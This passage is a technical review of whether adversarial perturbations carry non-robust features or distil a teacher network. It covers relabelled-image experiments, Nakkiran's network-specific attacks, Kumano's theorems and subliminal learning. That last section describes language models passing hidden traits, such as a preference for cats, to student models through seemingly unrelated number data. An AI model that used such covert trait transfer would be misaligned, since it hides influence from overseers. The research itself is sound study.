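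This is a plausible account of the CIFAR-10 student, but a green background is visible and probably robust. Raising the green value by 0.1 in half of a CIFAR-10 picture's 1,024 pixels changes the picture by about 2.3 in the L2 norm, more than four times the budget of 0.5. The example shows how a student can learn real features from wrong labels, but not that those features are non-robust. Wallace's experiment is therefore compatible with the original thesis but is not evidence for its central claim.

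The explanation is less natural for the student that trained on images of clothes. Engstrom and colleagues can still call this feature learning, because the student learned useful features of MNIST. But it never saw a digit, and only the teacher's role explains how it acquired those features. The distillation view includes that role, which the word "feature" leaves out.

### How many labels specify a network

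Engstrom and colleagues also argue that labels on a limited set of images cannot fully specify a deep network. They rely on the VC-dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. For two classes, it is the largest k such that the family can label some set of k points in all 2^k possible ways. Straight lines in a plane have a VC-dimension of 3 because they can label three points that are not in a row in all eight ways, but cannot label any four points in all sixteen.

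A family with VC-dimension k contains at least 2^k classifiers that label some set of k points differently. A set of m labels has at most 2^m possible patterns, so if m is less than k, at least two of those classifiers must agree on all m labels. Engstrom and colleagues say that neural networks have a VC-dimension larger than their training sets, which would mean that the labels cannot always identify the teacher. They contrast this with linear classifiers in d dimensions, for which they say that d + 1 labelled points are enough. (They are answering an analogy with logistic regression, which Wallace's published comment does not contain.)

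The claim about linear classifiers is wrong for hard labels, because the VC-dimension gives only a minimum number of labels. Many lines fit three labelled points in a plane, and in the earlier example of the disc, even unlimited points from the two wedges left a wide range of rules. About d points can be enough if the teacher's numerical outputs are also known, because each output gives one equation for the unknown weights. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) count 784 such outputs for a one-layer network on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels.

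For deep networks, the argument would also rule out ordinary learning. CIFAR-10's 50,000 correct labels do not specify a single network either, but ordinary training on them gives 95.3% accuracy. Many networks fit the training labels, and training tends to find one that also works on similar new images. Similarly, a student can match its teacher on natural test images without matching it on every possible input.

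Wallace's student trained on pictures of clothes is a direct counterexample. Its 60,000 hard labels did not determine the teacher's answer for every possible picture, but the student still reached 94.5% on digits, compared with the teacher's 99.1%. The VC-dimension argument shows only that the student could have learned something else.

Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, tested this kind of transfer on CIFAR-10. Their teacher, an AlexNet, scored 83.03%, and a smaller version of the same network learned from its soft labels on various images:

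| Images used to train the student | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 14.38% |
| Random noise, chosen so that the teacher's answers cover the classes evenly | 31.30% |
| The same balanced noise, with data augmentation | 67.40% |
| House numbers and TinyImageNet photographs, balanced and augmented | 79.19% |
| Original CIFAR-10 training images | 81.78% |

A ResNet-18 student trained only on house numbers and TinyImageNet reached 92.92%, compared with 95.58% for its ResNet-34 teacher. These results used soft labels, whereas Wallace's used hard labels. TinyImageNet also includes animals and vehicles, so it resembles CIFAR-10 more than clothes resemble digits. The noise results are harder to explain by such similarity, since random pixels do not show animals or vehicles.

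Engstrom and colleagues' other evidence is that Milli and colleagues could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random Gaussian noise. Milli and colleagues report that performance on CIFAR-10 fell sharply with these inputs. Their figures are for a small convolutional network, whose student reached only 11% after 10,000 predictions. But when they used real CIFAR-10 photographs, a ResNet-18 student reached 75% from predictions alone. The network was not too complex to learn from its predictions, so the noise must have caused much of the failure. Nayak and colleagues suggest one reason. Their teacher assigned noise images to the ten classes very unevenly, so a student would learn little about many of the boundaries between classes.

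Depending on the inputs, labels that match the teacher's answers can be enough for a student to recover most of the teacher's skill. This dependence on the inputs is a weaker result than Engstrom and colleagues wanted to show, but it still means matching labels do not guarantee a good student.

### What carries the information in the random-label set

Wallace's claim that the perturbations are unnecessary does not extend to the random-label set, where a random draw sets each label t without regard to the image or the teacher. Before PGD changes anything,

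P( t = c | x, teacher ) = 1/10 for every class c. (7)

Before PGD perturbs the images, two teachers that disagreed about every photograph would give the same distribution of image-label pairs. The pairing therefore contains no information about the teacher or the true classes. PGD is the only step that uses the teacher, so whatever the student learns about the classes from its labels must come through the perturbations.

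But this argument does not tell us what the perturbations contain. PGD builds them from the teacher's gradients, so they could carry information about the teacher as well as about the data. With a linear teacher, they contain the teacher itself. Take a two-class teacher that predicts the sign of w·x. The strongest L2 perturbation towards t is δ = ε · t · w/|w|, and since t² = 1 and random labels average zero,

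E[ t · (x + δ) ] = E[ t ] · E[ x ] + ε · w/|w| = ε · w/|w|. (8)

Averaging the training images, each multiplied by its label, therefore gives a vector in the same direction as the teacher's weights. A linear student that starts with zero weights moves in this direction on its first full-batch gradient step. The signal would be easy to detect in a set the size of CIFAR-10. The budget of 0.5 comes to about 0.009 per pixel value, while the average over 50,000 images has a standard error of about 0.001 if pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25.

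A linear teacher has only one feature, w·x, so copying the teacher and learning its feature are the same thing. With a deep teacher, the gradient changes from image to image, and the student receives the photograph and the perturbation only as a sum. It therefore can't recover the teacher by simple averaging, but some of the same information may still reach the student.

Milli and colleagues make this more plausible by showing that a network's gradients reveal far more about it than its predictions do. With Gaussian inputs, their small CIFAR-10 student reached 11% when trained on 10,000 predictions and 50% when trained on gradients for only ten inputs. Their students trained directly on the gradients, which is much easier than learning from relabelled images. Still, their paper suggests how a teacher's knowledge could pass through its perturbations, even though Engstrom and colleagues cite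 it against the idea that a student could recover a teacher from its labels.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran tested whether any perturbation that fools the teacher is enough. He suspected that ordinary PGD changes an image in two ways. When it pushes a dog towards "plane", for example, it may make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, while also exploiting peculiarities of the particular network. He tried to make perturbations that exploit only the peculiarities.

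To do this, he trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the teacher and ten more from different random starting weights. His attack then minimised the loss

L( f, x, t ) + average over i of L( f_i, x, y ), (9)

where f is the teacher, f_1 to f_10 are the other networks, t is the target class and y is the true class. The first part rewards changes that make the teacher answer t. The second penalises changes that draw the other ten networks away from the right answer. The attack therefore favours directions to which only the teacher responds.

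Nakkiran ran this attack and ordinary PGD for ten steps, under an L2 budget of 2.5 with steps of 0.5 and under an L∞ budget of 8/255 with steps of 2/255. The L∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. He measured how often the teacher, and then a newly trained ResNet-18, classified the perturbed images as the target class. Finally, he trained students on fixed-label sets made with each attack.

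| Budget and attack | Teacher answers target | New network answers target | Student's clean accuracy | Student's shifted-label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L∞, Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, ordinary PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, Nakkiran's attack | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both attacks produced labels that nearly always matched the teacher's answers. With the L2 budget, the match rates differed by only 0.6 percentage points, but the students' clean accuracies differed by 30 points. Engstrom and colleagues consider this decisive, arguing that the distillation view cannot distinguish Nakkiran's sets from ordinary PGD sets, since both consist of images labelled as the teacher would label them. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that enough matching labels will recover a teacher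 from any inputs.

It also links what a student can learn to what other networks respond to. Engstrom and colleagues added Nakkiran's set to their comparison of the five architectures and found that it fitted the same trend, in which a new network learned little from perturbations that rarely fooled other networks. That supports their explanation in terms of shared features, but those features could be robust or non-robust.

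### Whether the shifted rule got in the way

A defender of distillation could object that the perturbations may have contained enough information to copy the teacher, but that Nakkiran's students had an easier rule to learn. The shifted rule, which relies on what is visible in the image, fits every label in a fixed-label set, and the students' high shifted-label scores show that they mostly learned it.

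The attack may even have pushed the student further towards the shifted rule. The second part of the loss in (9) falls when the other networks give the true class a higher probability. Nothing else restrains this part, so the attack could strengthen the cat features in a cat image labelled "deer". The effect is probably small, because networks that already give the true class a probability near 1 have little loss left to reduce.

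However, the PGD students had the same rule available and learned it much less completely. To explain the difference, the defender has to say that Nakkiran's perturbations carried less information about the teacher, or carried it in a form that was harder to learn. This keeps a version of distillation but gives up the idea that matching labels are enough. The content of the perturbations then matters, as Engstrom and colleagues claim.

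Random labels provide a direct test, because they leave no shifted rule to learn. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, whose replication of the random-label experiment came up earlier, also reports this version of Nakkiran's experiment. The researchers used the same kind of loss, with four other networks instead of ten, and trained students on both kinds of label:

| Perturbations | Random-label student, clean accuracy | Fixed-label student, clean accuracy |
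|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Adjusted so as not to fool the other networks | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The random-label student scored barely above the 10% expected by chance, even without a competing rule. Competition with the shifted labels therefore cannot be the main reason students fail to learn from such perturbations. The small margin over chance could come from features the adjustment did not remove, since the paper warns that some leakage may be hard to avoid. The paper does not state the perturbation budget for these sets, which makes the exact figures harder to compare with Nakkiran's.

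A less obvious weakness in both experiments is that the adjusted perturbations are fragile. The 2026 researchers took test images perturbed with a budget of 16/255 per pixel value and applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they used as data augmentation. The teacher still gave the target label to images from ordinary PGD 95.1% of the time. For the adjusted perturbations, this fell from 98.1% to 3.9%, and the teacher went back to the true class in 85.7% of cases.

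If the students trained with augmentation, most of the adjusted images they saw had labels that no longer matched the teacher's answers, so their failure would be weak evidence about whether matching labels are enough. Nakkiran does not list augmentation among the experimental details, and the 2026 paper describes it for its main models without saying whether these students used it. Training the students on unaugmented images would settle the question. Until then, the experiments are strong evidence against the strong form of distillation, but not quite the disproof that Engstrom and colleagues describe.

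### Measuring shared features

The score that *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* gives to individual perturbations, described earlier, builds on Nakkiran's distinction. A score near zero marks a perturbation as a bug. If F is the average output of the four other networks, the score is

JS_Δ = JS( F(x), F(x′) ) / ρ, (10)

where x is the original image and x′ the perturbed one. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The number ρ is the average distance between clean images from the original and target classes. Dividing by it corrects for networks that are generally more or less confident.

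For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10 fell from 64.3% at 1/255 to 39.6% at 3/255, as mentioned earlier, and 14.5% at 5/255. Weak attacks thus often exploit peculiarities of one network, while stronger ones mostly change something that the other networks also detect. This agrees with Nakkiran's conclusion that standard PGD finds features, at least at the budgets he used.

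The original CIFAR-10 sets had a smaller budget, 0.5 in the L2 norm, which these figures do not cover directly. The smallest perturbation that manipulates shared features averaged 0.38 in the L2 norm and 0.013 per pixel value. At that ratio, a budget of 0.5 corresponds to roughly 4.4/255, which is between two of the tested levels, so between 15% and 40% of the original perturbations might have been bugs. This conversion between different attacks is rough, but it suggests that a student can learn well even if a sizeable minority of its training images teach it little.

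For adversarially trained networks, the share of bugs stayed high up to larger perturbation sizes. It was 36.6% of successful attacks at 8/255 and 3.5% at 32/255. This may be another reason students learned so little from perturbations made with a robust teacher, besides the failure of many of them to change the teacher's prediction.

The score depends on the assumption that whatever the four other networks respond to is a feature of the data. These networks share the attacked network's architecture, training images and training method, so they could also share biases that come from the design rather than the photographs. The paper acknowledges that the assumption may fail for some architectures and datasets. A low score is good evidence that a perturbation exploits one particular network, but a high score could mean that the perturbation changes a real feature of the classes or exploits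 a weakness common to networks of that design.

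## Whether students learn features of the data or quirks of the teacher

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as patterns in the data that predict the classes. Any good learner could find them. But each perturbation comes from one trained network, and it may also contain quirks of that network, such as effects of its random starting weights or of chance patterns in its training sample. A student trained on the relabelled images could learn both.

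### What a linear teacher passes on

With a linear teacher, one can calculate exactly what the student receives. Equation (8) gave the average over unlimited random-label images. On a real training set, a simple student can compare m₊, the average of all images labelled +1, with m₋, the average of all images labelled −1. Half the difference is

(m₊ − m₋) / 2 = ε · w/|w| + noise. (11)

The subtraction cancels whatever both groups have in common, such as their overall brightness. Some noise remains, because two random halves of a collection never have exactly the same average.

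The figures used with equation (8) are 50,000 images, a budget of 0.5 and pixel values with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the 3,072 pixel values are independent, the noise of about 0.0011 in each adds up to a length of about 0.0011 × √3,072 ≈ 0.06. The signal has a length of 0.5, about eight times the length of the noise, so the student's direction is only about 7° from the teacher's. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels have similar colours. This leaves the typical length of the noise unchanged but concentrates it in broad, smooth patterns, so the student would make its largest errors in those patterns.

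Equation (11) holds whatever w, the teacher's direction, contains. Suppose that w is made up of 0.6 of a robust feature, 0.7 of a non-robust feature and 0.39 of a pattern that the teacher fitted to accidents in its training sample, all at right angles to each other. With a budget of 0.5, PGD moves each image by 0.30, 0.35 and 0.19 along these three directions, and the student learns all three in the teacher's proportions. Goh's leakage is the robust part of this movement (0.30), the original thesis concerns the non-robust part (0.35), and Wallace's distillation is the transfer of all three. In the linear case, then, leakage and distillation describe the same event, and the remaining dispute is over how much of w is robust. The student learns the accidental pattern even though it does nothing for clean accuracy. If the teacher had never been trained, the student would recover the teacher's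 random weights just as precisely and score at chance.

With fixed labels and two classes, half the difference between the average images for the two labels also includes half the true difference between the classes, with the wrong sign. If the average pictures of the two classes differ by only 0.02 per pixel value, this term has a length of about 0.55, which is larger than the signal. A student that only compares averages would mostly learn the wrong rule. Real students did better on the fixed-label set, so they must have separated the perturbations from the visible content in some more flexible way.

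### Perturbations as sums of training images

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, extend this reasoning to a simple neural network. It has one hidden layer, fixed output weights and two classes, and it trains for an unlimited time. They assume that the training images are nearly perpendicular to each other, meaning that the products of their pixel values sum to almost zero for every pair. Under these conditions, an earlier theorem by Frei and colleagues shows that the network separates the classes exactly as a linear classifier would, with weights

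w = Σ_k λ_k · y_k · x_k. (12)

The sum runs over the teacher's training images x_k with their labels y_k, which are +1 or −1. The numbers λ_k are positive and lie between fixed bounds, so no single image dominates. The strongest perturbation towards a target t is again ε · t · w/|w|. Each perturbation is therefore a faint blend of all the teacher's training images, with one class added and the other subtracted.

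A blend of this kind "encodes" the training images only in a limited sense. When the images are perpendicular, the dot product of w with any training image x_k is λ_k · y_k · |x_k|², which has the same sign as the label. Someone who already has the image and knows the target can therefore work out the image's label from a single perturbation. They could not reconstruct the images from it, because many different collections of images have the same sum. In a later paper, Kumano and colleagues write that in such cases one perturbation contains all the training data and labels "without loss of information". That claim is too strong unless the reader already has the images.

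Their main theorem gives the student's decision boundary as the sum of two terms. The first comes from the visible images and their mismatched labels. The second comes from the perturbations and has the same sign as the teacher's decision boundary. When the labels are random, the contributions of the visible images largely cancel out. For a test image that weakly resembles all the training images, the first term is at most of order d/N, where d is the number of pixel values and N the number of images, while the second is of order d/√N. With a large enough training set, the second term dominates and the student classifies the image as the teacher does. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images without weakly resembling many others.

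The researchers also considered perturbations added to random noise instead of photographs. This removes the possibility that, for example, a picture of a frog labelled "horse" has a horse in the background. The theorem is stronger in this case, and the student agrees with the teacher on almost any input.

In an experiment that illustrates the theorem's scope, Kumano and colleagues trained a teacher on random noise with random labels. They then perturbed 10,000 new noise points against the teacher and trained a student on them. When the points had 10,000 dimensions, the student correctly classified 99% of the teacher's training points, which it had never seen. With 100 dimensions, it classified 63% correctly. Students trained on unperturbed noise stayed near 50%.

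The classes in this experiment were assigned at random, so no rule learned from them could hold for new points. The student had recovered what the teacher had memorised, although the paper presents the result as evidence that perturbations contain class features. Wallace's demonstration with 32 points was far weaker evidence of the same thing. In this setting at least, perturbations pass on whatever the teacher has learned, whether or not it holds beyond the training set.

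The researchers also trained students on real images, using a six-layer network for the two simpler collections and a larger one for CIFAR-10:

| Dataset | L2, random labels | L2, fixed labels | A few pixels changed, random labels | L2, on noise instead of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 28.4% | 27.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 10.5% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 54.9% | 10.2% |

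The random labels for perturbed photographs came only from the nine wrong classes, so no image kept its true label. The CIFAR-10 student still scored well above the 63.3% reported in the original paper. A CIFAR-10 student also learned a good deal from images with only a few changed pixels, which fits the idea that very different perturbations can contain parts of the same sum.

The last column is less favourable, because perturbations added to noise taught the student nothing on CIFAR-10. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise is too unlike photographs for a student to extract anything useful from it. A deep teacher's gradient also changes from image to image, so its gradients on noise may include little of what it uses to classify photographs.

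CIFAR-10 is also far from meeting the theorem's assumptions. For 50,000 images of equal length, the theorem requires the cosine between any two of them to be below 1/150,000, but that many vectors cannot all be so close to perpendicular in 3,072 dimensions. The perturbed images must be nearly perpendicular as well, which on a set of this size would keep the perturbation budget below about 0.1 instead of 0.5. The paper also states that it does not consider whether the perturbations are robust or non-robust, so the theorem is as consistent with a leaked robust feature as with an invisible one.

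### Students with different starting weights

In their later paper, on wide networks, Kumano and colleagues drop the condition that images be perpendicular and allow any data distribution, budget and training time. But they require a very wide hidden layer, whose number of units grows at least as fast as the square of d. In such a network, each weight moves so little during training that almost every hidden unit responds to the same inputs as it did at the start. Researchers call this lazy training, and it makes the network nearly linear in its weights.

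For the simplest loss, the perturbation of image x_n then points along

(T/N) · Σ_k y_k · Φ(x_n, x_k) · x_k + ξ_n, (13)

with the sign reversed if the target is −1. T is the teacher's training time, and Φ is a positive number that is larger for more similar images, so the teacher's training images that resemble x_n count for more in its perturbation.

In equation (13), the sum represents what the teacher learned from its training images, while the remainder ξ_n includes the contribution of its random starting weights. The sum can grow in proportion to the training time and to √d, while the remainder stays roughly constant. The quirks of the starting weights should therefore make up only a small part of the perturbation when the network is trained for a long time and its inputs are high-dimensional.

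The starting weights also have little effect on the label-weighted sum of images. Φ is an average over all the random weights a network could start with, and a very wide network comes close to that average whatever its starting weights. In the theorem, the teacher and student start with independent weights, but the student can still copy the teacher because both respond to the same sum.

The theorem guarantees that the student matches the teacher on a test input if the input is far enough from the decision boundary for both networks, and if two simplified formulas, one for each network, have the same sign. The second condition assumes much of what one would like to prove, which is that the main terms agree. The theorem then shows that the remaining terms do not undo this agreement. The formulas agree when a test image correlates consistently with the training images of one class. They may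 disagree when it correlates positively with half of those images and negatively with the other half.

Experiments suggest that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary. The researchers used artificial data with 100 dimensions, networks with 100 hidden units and a budget of only 0.01, and the students still learned from the perturbations alone. The theorem would require more than 10,000 hidden units and a much larger budget.

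Neither paper deals with deep networks. Kumano and colleagues point out that their perturbations contain only low-level features, namely the training images themselves, whereas deep networks respond to more abstract ones. They see their theorems as support for the original thesis. But the theorems show only that a student agrees with its teacher, not that the teacher is right, so they support the distillation view just as well.

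### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the best-known version. Researchers tell a language model in a prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a second model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model sometimes answers "cat".

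A version with handwritten digits is closer to the relabelled-image setting. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran it with 100 random seeds. Their network had ten outputs for the MNIST digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher only on the digit outputs, but the extra outputs also changed because they depend on the same hidden layers.

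The student began with the same starting weights as the teacher. It learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise, without seeing any digits or labels. When Kitkana and Arora then tested its ten digit outputs on real digits, it was right 55.3% of the time on average, compared with about 10% by chance. Individual runs ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%.

The reason lies in the shared starting point. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that describes how much each extra output responds to each weight. Near the starting point, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the student's by JΔ. A student that reduces the squared difference therefore takes its first step in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

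Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0. (14)

The student's step cannot point away from the change that taught the teacher to read digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to the digit outputs. In an idealised case where teacher and student each take a single step on one example, it shows that the student's digit scores cannot move against the direction that reduces the teacher's error. The argument holds only if both networks have the same J. If they start from different weights, the product in (14) can have either sign. The paper reports that its experiments confirm shared starting weights as "a strict prerequisite".

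Real training takes many steps, and the guarantee covers only the first. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured how well the student's updates aligned with updates that would have made it better at reading digits. The average cosine was only 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the aligned part from each update, the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its digit accuracy fell to 10.1%. The slight but persistent alignment had produced the whole effect, much as a very small correlation can be enough for leakage.

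Researchers disagree about how general the effect is in language models. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on whose size is called its rank. When they trained a model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers at rank 32, up from 8.9% before training, but in only 10.3% at rank 512. Without the system prompt used in training, the rank 32 figure was 12.9%, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the digit experiment works when all the weights are trained but not when only the biases are. The paper does not fully explain the digit version.

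The follow-ups agree more closely that a common origin matters. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a shared base model as necessary for the transfer, while *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) says only that the effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a reason. A student can recover the trait from the teacher's outputs only if both networks have the same internal structures linking the two. If training on similar data does not produce those structures by itself, the networks have to start out alike.

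### What shared weights imply for the relabelled images

Subliminal learning shows a gap in the original inference. Ilyas and colleagues reasoned that if a student generalises, its training data must contain patterns that hold for natural images. The digit student generalised after training on noise, with targets connected to digits only through the teacher's weights. Engstrom and colleagues had seen this kind of transfer as the one threat to their thesis, and it is possible, at least when the student and teacher share their starting weights.

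But networks of other architectures also learn from the relabelled images, and they cannot share the teacher's starting weights. If the students learned mainly by the route in (14), changing the architecture should have reduced their accuracy to about chance. The remaining explanation is that they learn from structures that training on similar data produces whatever weights a network starts from. In the wide-network theory, the sum in (13) is such a structure. Nakkiran's experiment is consistent with this explanation, since the student learned almost nothing from perturbations that only the teacher responded to.

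A student that shares the teacher's starting weights could still learn something from the perturbations that other students would not. One could test this by training two students on the same random-label set, one from the teacher's starting weights and the other from fresh ones. Any advantage for the first student would measure how much the perturbations convey about that particular network. In the original experiments, this effect could only have helped students that happened to start close to the teacher, which is extremely unlikely for networks with millions of random weights.

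Separately trained networks could still be alike in several ways. Menn and colleagues use features that people can recognise to explain why one perturbation fools many networks. If different networks rely on such features, perturbations made with different networks will alter some of the same ones. The networks in the relabelling experiments could also share biases from training on labelled images, since all of them were trained that way. Changing the starting point or the architecture would not reveal those biases.

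### Non-robust features under other training methods

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* tests this possibility with two versions of CIFAR-10, both made with the companion experiment's filtering method, which starts from unrelated photographs. The robust version was made using an adversarially trained classifier, with no limit on how much the images could change, and the non-robust version using an ordinary classifier and an L2 budget of 0.5.

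They then trained networks on each version by four methods: ordinary training with labels and three self-supervised methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise. Finally, they fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal features, using the labels of the same set, and tested it on ordinary images.

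The paper reports relative usefulness, which is a method's accuracy divided by the accuracy it reaches when trained on the original images. On CIFAR-10 with contrastive learning, the robust version scored 0.791 and the non-robust version 0.433. Across the four methods, the non-robust version scored as low as 0.307, while the robust version never scored below 0.791. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the non-robust version scored 0.645 with ordinary training but only 0.141 with diffusion. The robust version scored 0.880 and 0.861 respectively.

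The paper's claim that non-robust features are "largely useless" in self-supervised training is too strong for CIFAR-10. Elsewhere in the paper, a contrastive network trained on the original images reaches 78.5% accuracy. If that is also the baseline for relative usefulness here, a value of 0.433 means an accuracy of about 34%, more than three times chance.

They also reversed the test by making non-robust sets with self-supervised teachers, starting from random noise:

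| Teacher's training method | Ordinary student | Contrastive student | Masked-image student | Diffusion student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked images | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Students did best when they learned by the teacher's method. The gap was largest with the contrastive teacher, while with the masked-image teacher a contrastive student did almost as well as a masked-image one. Some of the differences may come from architecture, since the masked-image and diffusion methods each used its own kind of network. But the contrastive and ordinary students were both ResNet-18s, so network design cannot explain the drop from 60.0% to 18.7% between them.

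Adversarial examples followed the same pattern. They transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-V3 that were all trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s.

The faintness of the perturbations weakens the evidence, especially the main comparison. A perturbation of length 0.5 makes up about 0.1% of the variation in a CIFAR-10 picture (a squared length of 0.25, out of a total of 3,072 × 0.25² = 192). A network trained to fill in missing pixels gains almost nothing from modelling it and will mostly learn about the unrelated photograph underneath. The labels have no connection with that photograph, so the linear classifier does badly. Training with labels rewards finding the perturbation, because nothing else in the image predicts them. The low scores may therefore show that self-supervised methods overlook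 very faint signals, but they do not show that these signals would be useless at full strength in a natural image.

The researchers' follow-up also makes the difference between methods less clear. On CIFAR-10, an attack using the full contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simplified version that simply pushed the network's internal features away from their original values lowered it to 33.2%, and an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. Much of the poor transfer therefore came from the attack's objective rather than from a lack of common features.

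A defender of the original thesis could also reply that Ilyas and colleagues define a useful feature by its correlation with the label, which does not depend on the training method. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* uses a stricter definition, under which a feature is useful only if every method can learn good representations from it. A feature can fail this test and still predict the class of a new photograph, and ordinary classifiers would still be vulnerable because they rely on it.

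Robust features also do poorly on the stricter test. The paper trained ordinary networks on the robust version of CIFAR-10, as in the companion experiment from 2019, and attacked them with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks than PGD. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, the better of two versions was only 18.9% accurate. With contrastive training on a robust set and a budget of 4/255 per pixel value, accuracy fell to 0.2%. Every method could still use the visible content of these images, but its robustness did not carry over, so robustness also seems to depend partly on how a network learns.

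On balance, these results favour the view that non-robust features depend partly on how a network learns, but are not specific to a single teacher. The theory of Kumano and colleagues suggests why. The sum in (12) consists of real photographs, but the labels determine which ones are added and which are subtracted. Two networks trained on the same labelled photographs will therefore arrive at similar sums, even from different starting weights. Nothing would lead a network trained without the labels to form that sum.
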